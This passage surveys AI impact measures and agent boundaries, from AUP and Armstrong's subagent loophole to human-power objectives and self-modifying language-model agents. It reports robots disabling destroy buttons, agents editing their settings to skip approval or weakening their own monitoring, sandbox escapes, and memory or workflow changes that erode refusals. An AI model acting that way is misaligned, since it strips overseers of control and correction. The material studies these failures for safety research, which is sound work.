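Demski and Garrabrant warn that a small chance isn't always enough. They imagine an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to end badly. By the same reasoning, if a robot would stand idle only when its hardware failed, it would compare its actions with a world in which it was broken. AUP would then treat almost any action as a large gain in ability.

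### Three places to draw the line

Designers could draw a boundary around everything that should count as the agent, then measure what all of it could achieve by working together towards an auxiliary goal. The boundary should include the robot's memory, its arm and any subagent it builds, but not Armstrong's rolling boulder. In Armstrong's corridor, the penalty would then use the combined ability of the builder and its subagent, which is 0.9, instead of the builder's 0.43.

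| Line | Memory | Arm | Subagent | Rolling boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What designers want | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| Physical casing | inside if on board | inside | outside | outside |
| Input-output channel | depends on the wiring | outside | outside | outside |
| Whatever the agent controls or designed | inside | inside | inside | inside |

The casing is the easiest boundary to draw, but it doesn't work for the subagent, which has its own casing, or for memory if the robot keeps its notes on a server elsewhere. If the measure ignores whatever is inside the casing, a robot with a storage compartment could put the vase in it, and the vase would no longer count as part of the world.

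The input-output line follows the textbook rule that the agent is whatever turns observations into actions. This makes the arm part of the world, which doesn't weaken AUP, because Q\* still covers everything the agent could do by sending commands to the arm. Memory is harder to place, because a note belongs to the agent if the robot's policy reads it directly, but to the world if the robot has to open a file and receives the contents as an observation.

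This boundary also fails for an independent subagent, which takes no commands from the robot. The channel may not be well defined either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each could see itself as choosing for both or only for itself.

A boundary that includes everything the agent controls or designed would include the subagent. But it would also include the boulder, because the robot chose where to push it, and a shelf that the robot put up last week. Requiring both control and design would exclude the boulder once it was rolling, but it would also exclude an arm fitted at the factory and the subagent, whose builder gave up control on purpose.

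### A causal test for agents

Unlike the boulder, the subagent might have acted differently if its actions had had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

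They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

An experimenter now makes the cheese nine times as likely to be on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the cheese's location, it responded earlier because its choice affected whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that running experiments like these on every variable reveals which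 variables are decisions, which are goals and which agent each belongs to. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change.

If an experimenter moved the blue button in the corridor, a subagent that plans its own route would change course, while the boulder would keep rolling as before. But many subagents can't adapt in this way. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a finished thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't respond differently if the heater started to cool the room. The same is true of a trained policy that has stopped learning. Each passes the test when considered together with the process that created it, since the thermostat's designers would have built it differently and training would have produced a different policy.

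A subagent with a fixed program would therefore pass only if the test included its builder. But then the boulder would pass too, because the robot would have pushed it another way if the corridor had bent differently.

The procedure can't separate two agents that share a goal. When a robot assistant and a person are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences, for example, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this flaw, but it is useful for drawing a wider boundary. Armstrong's subagent can have the same goal as its builder, and the procedure would then treat the two as one agent. The builder could probably avoid this by giving the subagent a slightly different goal. The boundary would also include any person who shared the robot's goal.

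The result depends on which variables the designer includes. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. If a model included the boulder's path but not the robot's push, the procedure would label the path as a decision. The result also depends on the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, one component picks actions and another predicts their rewards. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of this system and one in a coarser model.

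The causal test is also hard to apply in practice, because the robot needs to calculate the penalty before it acts, when the subagent it might build doesn't exist and nobody can experiment on it. The test can help designers check a boundary, but it doesn't give them one they can put into a formula.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

A measure of people's abilities doesn't need such a boundary around the robot. If people can't get out of a building, they have lost the same ability whether the robot, a subagent or a boulder blocked the door.

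Krakovna's later work went part of the way towards such a measure. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, such as put flowers in the vase. The agent gets an extra reward for being able to do whatever comes next:

extra reward = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V\*ᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. V\*ᵢ(s) is γᴺ if the agent would need N steps to reach that state from s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before then, because γ is also the probability that the current task continues for another step.

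On its own, this reward encourages the agent to become more capable. If a stronger arm lets the robot put a crate on a shelf, one more future task becomes possible and the reward rises. The reward also gives the robot a reason to take away a diner's sushi, as the initial-state baseline did.

The solution is to imagine a reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have finished. Suppose the real agent needs three steps and the reference agent needs five. With γ = 0.9, the value is γ⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of γ³ ≈ 0.73. The real agent gains nothing by being faster than the reference agent, or by being able to do something the reference agent can't, so it has no reason to fit the arm or take the sushi.

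In gridworlds, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* found that the version with a reference agent avoided both side effects and interference. Without the reference agent, the robot interfered with events unrelated to its task. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state failed when the task required an irreversible action.

The future tasks are still tasks for the robot, though, so the robot that can unlock the fire door by radio would lose almost nothing by locking people in.

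### Counting what others can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's future abilities with other people's prospects. In the basic version, the agent works alone until it finishes its task, and then others act. At the last step, the agent's reward is:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible value function for someone who acts later, and P(V) is its probability. V can be calculated without assuming that people act optimally. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's matter.

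Suppose someone inside the building would get a reward of 1 for reaching the street, two moves away. With γ at 0.9, that reward is worth 0.81 while the door is open and 0 once the robot has locked it. With α₂ at 1, locking the door reduces the robot's reward by 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The reduction would be the same if a subagent locked the door, as long as the value estimates took the subagent's behaviour into account. Breaking its own arm would not reduce this part of the robot's reward unless somebody needed its help later.

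Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box. Both need the only key to the factory, and every step costs 1. In one version they act at the same time, and the second agent follows a fixed routine. With α₁ at 1, the results depended on α₂:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
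| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key means a loss of 1 for the first agent but spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Even a very small weight on others therefore prevents most of the harm.

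A large weight can produce new side effects. In another example, the shortest path to an exit runs through somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent goes around. With a weight of 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well. The fence is a side effect in the usual sense, because nobody asked for it.

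A more cautious variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Alamdari and colleagues compared the variants in a world where several agents take turns playing with a doll. The first agent left the doll close to most of the others under the basic reward, but left it where it was under the cautious variant, because moving the doll would have put it further from one of them.

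All the variants need value functions for other people, and Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic ones. There is also no obvious way to compare one person's rewards with another's. The agent may also have a reason never to finish its task, since it is penalized for the harm it has done only when the task ends.

### Human power as the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, drop the separate task altogether. Their robot's only objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It doesn't try to guess which goal anyone actually has. It calculates power as follows:

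1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate V, roughly the probability that the person would achieve the goal, given how people behave and what the robot is going to do.
2. Add up the squares of these values to get X for each person. The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits.
3. Combine everyone's X into the robot's reward for the current state, U = −(Σ 1/X)^η, where η is slightly above 1.

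The robot then favours actions that lead to higher U over time. It chooses with some randomness, partly because fully maximising an imperfect measure might sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out.

Squaring the values favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

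Adding reciprocals protects whoever has the least power. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum of 1/X is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and the robot can't compensate by giving the other person more power, however much it gives.

Heitzig and Potham tried this in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help even when the robot isn't given a task. The test gives little evidence about safety, because the world contained one person and no way for the robot to gain power by reducing that person's.

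Changes to the robot count only through their effects on people. If it breaks its arm and can no longer help, people lose power, so the robot has a reason to look after itself. But it isn't penalized for becoming far more capable. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and shares everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power than the people it is helping. AUP counts gains in the agent's ability partly to prevent this.

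Shutdown is also a problem. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive revised formulas from a list of axioms and analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often, or helps them so much that even a pause would greatly reduce their power. They leave experiments with the revised formulas to a later paper.

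To measure human power, the robot must also know who the people are. Each person adds a negative term to U, so the score would rise if somebody were left out of the count. The robot must therefore be unable to edit the list of people, just as it must be unable to edit its penalty. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could become hard in large settings.

The robot also needs a model of what people would do in pursuit of each goal, including their habits and mistakes. In one example from the 2026 paper, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot does best by having each command confirmed once before it acts. A robot with an inaccurate model might wait for too many confirmations or too few. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" model, in which people seem to have more power than they do, and the robot would then score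 well without helping anyone.

### Scores from outside evaluators

Overman and Bayati avoid modelling people's abilities by asking outside evaluators to score each action. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of AUP's penalty:

penalty(s,a) = Σ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from evaluator i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a simple safety rule or anything else that produces a number. The agent gives each available action a score U(s,a), and the method picks the action with the highest U(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a).

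The weight λ changes after every step:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ measures how bad the action turned out to be, from 0 to 1, and α is the average loss the designers will accept. The step size η sets how fast λ moves. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore stays level overall when one step in ten has a loss of 1 and the others have no loss.

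Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks as the number of steps grows. The proof requires that the default action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. The guarantee is loose in a short run. For example, if λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 0.8, the average loss over 100 steps could still exceed α by 9 percentage points.

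They tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the actions for the player, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, each concerned with a different value such as honesty or fairness. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the default was whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted violations beyond that minimum. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

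| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, CCO cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. The reward was slightly higher, but this means little because the spread between runs was 7 points or more. The results are good evidence that the method can adjust λ to meet a target, but weaker evidence that the evaluators could recognise a safe action by themselves, because the method used the violation counts to choose the default.

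CCO has no fixed rule about changes inside the agent. An evaluator could object to a stored password, a new planning program or a subagent, even if none of them changed Q\*. But the evaluator has to see the change first, and if it reads only the next proposed action, it may not know what the agent has written to its memory. Adjusting λ has a similar limit, because a stored password causes no loss until somebody uses it. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when feedback is delayed, but each step of possible delay loosens it. They also say that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

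Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also discourages actions that the evaluators score higher than the default. If five evaluators each score the default 6 out of 10, an action they all score 8 gets a penalty of 10, the same as an action they all score 4.

### Can a measure do without human values?

Each of these repairs needs information about people that AUP was meant to do without, such as who they are, what they might want or what an evaluator would object to. In a discussion of AUP with Turner, Rohin Shah argued that something like this is unavoidable, because no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the AI able to do useful things.

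Any two of these goals are easy to combine. If an agent can gain at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except doing nothing prevents catastrophes without depending on human values, but the agent never acts. Removing the penalty makes the agent useful, still without depending on human values, but doesn't prevent catastrophes. Shah doubted that a measure could meet all three because the size of a change is different from how much people mind it.

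Shah's example was an AI asked to design a robot to care for elderly people. AUP might block the task because the design would have too large an effect. If AUP allowed the task, Shah expected that it would also allow some other plan that ended in catastrophe. The design itself might help people build a dangerous AI.

Turner thought AUP could partly account for people's values without anyone specifying them. If the agent expects people to switch it off for doing something they hate, it predicts a large change in its own abilities and therefore a large penalty. Shah replied that the more AUP depends on people's approval, the less independent of values it is. Approval also may not be enough to let the agent act. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent might know that everyone wanted it to intervene and still be unable to do so without exceeding its penalty limit.

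Krakovna was willing to give up independence from values. In her view, an impact measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of what people want. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of things people care about and hope that these protect the rest. Ease of design seems a reasonable standard for measures of human power too, since their designers need to know who the people are and what they could want, but not what each person does want.

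Turner replied mainly that it was too early to call the combination impossible, since one person had developed AUP in two months and it had already solved several problem that had seemed impossible for impact measures. Turner added that people often can't tell whether something is impossible or they just don't yet see how to do it. Turner claimed only that the remaining problems might be fixable, not that AUP was safe for very capable AI. Shah agreed that the impossibility claim was unproven and restated it more cautiously, saying that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

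## What counts as the self in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model, carries out the commands in the model's reply, sends back the results and repeats this until it finishes the task. Unlike a robot, it has no casing to suggest where the agent ends and the world begins. Its parts may sit on several computers, and many of them are ordinary files. Anyone who wants such an agent to avoid side effects has to decide which of those files belong to the agent and which belong to the world.

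### The parts of an agent

The model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds to text. The context window holds the text the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent. The other parts vary by product, so the table gives only the usual arrangement.

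| Part | Who can change it | How long a change lasts | What it affects later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training; the agent only if its set-up lets it train itself | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everything the model does |
| Context window | The user, the tools and the agent, with every message | Until the session ends or the text drops out | The rest of the session |
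| Saved memory | The agent, and often the user | Until someone deletes it | Any later session that loads it |
| System prompt | The deploying company; the agent if it can edit the file | Until someone edits it again | Every session that uses it |
| Tool code | Developers; the agent if it can write its own tools | Until someone replaces it | Every task that uses the tool |
| Settings and permissions | The user or an administrator; the agent if it can edit the file | Until someone resets them | Which actions are possible, and which need approval |
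| Copies it starts | The agent, through the instructions it gives them | Until they finish or someone stops them | Whatever the copies do, even after the original has finished |

A change to any of these parts can alter what the agent later does to the world. A misleading sentence in the context window usually disappears when the session ends, but the same sentence in saved memory could affect hundreds of later tasks.

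Under the textbook definition, the agent is whatever turns observations into actions. The weights are therefore part of the agent, while a memory file is part of the environment, because the agent reads it like any other file. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's policy more broadly, as the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which the agent calls the model and combines the results). On this definition, an agent that saves a note has changed its own policy. Both definitions predict the same behaviour, but an impact penalty that exempts changes to the agent itself would count the note under the textbook definition and ignore it under the paper's.

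Weights alone don't determine what counts as one agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with looser safeguards in Mythos for work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They are one agent if the self is only the weights, but two if it also includes the settings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. A single conversation can therefore involve two sets of weights.

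### A rule against changing anything else

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates, and the agent's instructions include the rule "change nothing outside the task". The agent repairs the function but also changes its memory and settings and starts a copy of itself. The table shows what the rule allows under two boundaries.

| Change | Memory, settings and copies count as self | Every file and running program counts as world |
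|---|---|---|
| Repairs the date function | allowed | allowed |
| Saves a note that the project's tests take four minutes | allowed | forbidden |
| Saves a note that this user dislikes requests for approval | allowed | forbidden |
| Edits its settings so that it can run any command without asking | allowed | forbidden |
| Starts a copy that reruns the tests every hour from now on | allowed | forbidden |

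Neither boundary is much use. The first lets the agent remove the user's control over every later command without breaking the rule, while the second stops it from even remembering how long the tests take. The same problem arose with the robot, when a count of changed variables treated the copied password like a stored route.

*VeriHarm-Bench*, a benchmark for coding agents, gets further by classifying outcomes without deciding what belongs to the agent. Under the criteria in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), an outcome is unintended if it meets four conditions:

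- The user didn't explicitly ask for it.
- A careful, competent agent could have completed the task without it.
- It violates a normal expectation about context or safety.
- It arises because the agent plausibly overgeneralised, misread the instruction or used too much of the control it had.

An outcome doesn't qualify if it results from a harmless choice about how to do the job, within the authority the user delegated. One of the benchmark's examples contrasts updating a single service's configuration, which a user may well request, with weakening the whole system's configuration, which exceeds that authority.

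The edited settings meet all four conditions, whoever owns the settings file. The note about the tests is probably a harmless choice. The note about approvals is harder to classify because nothing has happened yet. It might later lead the agent to be brief and polite, or to look for ways around the approval step. The criteria apply to outcomes that a harm test detects, but a test that examines only the project's files at the end of the task would miss this note. It would also miss the edited settings unless somebody thought to check them.

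### What happens when agents change their own parts

Shao and colleagues tested agents that change themselves as part of getting better at their work. Many of the changes made the agents less safe, though none was an attempt to cause harm or escape a penalty.

The clearest results concern memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with and without the summaries in its context. The weights were the same in both conditions. Without the summaries, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the requested code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and produced the requested code for 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the responses fell into neither group.

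A second experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of earlier actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. With no memory, none of the seven models acted unsafely in any case. With the histories, they acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the figure doesn't indicate how often deployed agents act unsafely. But the comparison shows that a model's memory alone can turn a safe response into a dangerous one.

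The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that kept its own records, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

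An impact measure would have had trouble penalizing that record when the agent saved it. The record was accurate, and it gave the agent no new ability, because the agent could already issue refunds. AUP would therefore have given it almost no penalty. "Twenty billion questions" would have counted the later refunds only if the agent had foreseen them. But a penalty that covered the shop's money could still have applied to each unjustified refund when the agent issued it. The internal exemption therefore does less damage here than it first appears to, as long as the penalty covers the eventual effect and still applies when that effect occurs.

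#### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write and keep a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second task involved a risky use of the same ability. An archive can contain file names that point outside the folder, so a tool that doesn't check them may overwrite a system file.

Across eight models, agents performed an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool itself was faulty. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting every new tool would therefore not have prevented nearly half of the failures, because nothing was wrong with the change when the agent made it. The 65.5% also includes carelessness that has little to do with self-modification,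 since an agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes.

Agents did even worse with other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the samples, and two refused 0.27% each.

The workflow experiment is the hardest to reconcile with any measure that counts changes. An automatic method improved a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. The original agent gave a single answer, while the improved version generated three independently and selected one. This change looks harmless, but the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, which were often more dangerous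 when the request was harmful. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

Self-training had a similar effect on the weights. Models that wrote their own practice problems and learned from them became less safe on every benchmark that Shao and colleagues used, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the collapse after the refund. One agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself to operate a computer, but did neither afterwards.

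### Side effects that nobody requested

These experiments changed the agent and then measured its behaviour. Other recent work starts from the agent's effects on the world. Most of it studies computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe departure from what the user wanted, when the instruction is harmless and nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. A series of steps can qualify even if each step looks innocent. The definition would cover an agent that copies a password on Monday and empties an account on Friday, provided the evaluator looks at both days. But it also requires coordinated action towards a harmful result and excludes errors that a more capable agent wouldn't make, so it doesn't cover the badly written archive tool, which could do just as much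 damage.

Another approach is to deduct points for side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that grades an agent's attempt at a task. A rubric written in advance can't list every possible mistake, such as putting an extra item in a shopping cart, so the system reviews the whole attempt a second time to look for mistakes the rubric doesn't cover. An unrequested side effect nearly always makes the agent fail on the outcome. It also lowers a separate score for how the agent worked, by an amount that depends on the side effect's severity.

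A developer who trained an agent on that second score would have something close to a side-effect penalty, though without a baseline. The penalty would also unintentionally exempt some changes the agent makes to itself, because the record of an attempt consists of screenshots and actions such as clicks and typing. The record would show an item the agent added to a cart, but it would include a note the agent wrote to its own memory only if the note appeared on the screen or among the logged actions.

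Developers also test whether agents stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with an explicit boundary meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. But such tests cover only actions that cross that boundary, so they would miss an agent that filled its memory with bad lessons or wrote an unsafe tool inside the sandbox.

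### Instructions, permissions and approval

In practice, developers restrain agents with a mix of written norms, permissions and approval steps. A written norm is text that tells the model how to behave, such as a line in a system prompt or a long public document like Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Norms can use ordinary words like "careful" and "reasonable", which no formula for d can, but they work only as far as the model follows them.

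Shao and colleagues measured how much a short instruction helps an agent that has already changed itself. For memory, they told the agent to treat its past experiences as references, not rules, and to decide for itself in the present situation. For the workflow, they told the agent to pay attention to safety when selecting an answer.

| What had changed | Measure | Before the change | After it | After it, with the instruction |
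|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past feedback | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every instruction helped, but none came close to restoring the original behaviour. A warning about other people's tools did more. When Shao and colleagues told agents to refuse any project they found unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0%. It still failed to refuse nearly a third of them, and the test didn't measure how many harmless projects a warned agent would refuse. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

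Permissions restrict the agent however the model interprets its instructions. If the software around the model blocks writes to a file, the agent can't edit that file. An approval step is a kind of permission in which the agent proposes a command and the software waits for a person to agree before running it. To limit changes the agent makes to itself, both have to cover the agent's own parts, and different parts need different treatment.

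Settings need the most protection because they determine which later commands require approval. If the coding agent can edit its settings file, every other permission holds only if the model leaves that file alone. The risk is practical. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

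Approval helps less with memory. Someone who had to approve the record of the refund would have seen an accurate entry about a satisfied customer. Letting people read and delete entries later, once their effects are visible, would probably be more useful. For tools, Shao and colleagues suggest two checks that they haven't tested. A program would scan each new tool for weaknesses before the agent could keep it, and a second language model would judge whether the tool was safe each time the agent reused it in a new setting. The second check is necessary because almost half the failures they recorded came from sound tools.

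None of these safeguards is a formal impact penalty, because none compares the agent's action with a baseline. Calibrated Collective Oversight is much closer to one, but Overman and Bayati tested it on text adventure games, not in a product. A permission rule is cruder than a penalty because it forbids an action whatever the benefit, but someone can write one for a particular file without first defining the agent.

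### Reward need not become the goal

The arguments about loopholes in AUP concern an agent that wants a high score, and that jams a joint or builds a subagent because it has worked out that doing so would lower its penalty. Turner later rejected the assumption, which underlies these arguments and much of the original work on AUP, that a reward function specifies what the agent will try to achieve. In Turner's later view, reward is often more like a setting that controls how strongly each training example changes the model.

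A simple training method shows what this means. After each attempt, the method adjusts the weights as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

A positive reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The reward appears in the training formula only as a multiplier, so nothing in the formula gives the model a desire for reward. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to sit without forming any beliefs about biscuits.

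The robot in Armstrong's corridor earned 0.05 by taking the winding route and 0.39 by disabling its ability to turn. A planner given the formula disables turning at once, but a robot that learns by the method above has to try it first. If each training attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of including that trick, there is only about a 10% chance that it happens even once in 100,000 attempts. Training can reward the trick only if it happens. When it does, that attempt changes the weights more than seven times as strongly as taking the winding route, and the habit may spread even though the robot never aimed at a lower penalty.

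This weakens some of the loophole arguments more than others. A robot could easily jam a joint by accident, but it is much less likely to find by chance a delay that holds its ability at exactly 0.43, or a subagent that waits two turns before it moves. Training might still arrive at such a plan gradually if rough versions of it already lower the penalty a little. A capable model that can work out how its training scores it could also propose the trick deliberately. Turner's point doesn't rule this out, because it is only that reward need not become a model's goal.

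The caveat doesn't help when the agent chooses actions by their penalized score. Most of the agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds did this, and so does Calibrated Collective Oversight. If one of the available actions exploits a gap in the measure, such a method will select it whether or not the underlying model has goals.

The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its penalty holds only if the penalty is part of the agent's goal. A model trained with a side-effect penalty may have learned only to walk round vases in rooms like the ones it trained in. It would then have no reason to exploit or protect the penalty, and might delete the file that contains it while cleaning up files.

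Finally, a score can influence a model without any training. In the customer-service simulation, the agent's memory contained the high rating and a description of what the agent had done to get it, but the weights didn't change. If a designer showed an agent its impact score after every task and let it keep records, the agent would have the same kind of history. It could learn from those records that some ways of working reliably get low scores, including making changes that the measure doesn't count.
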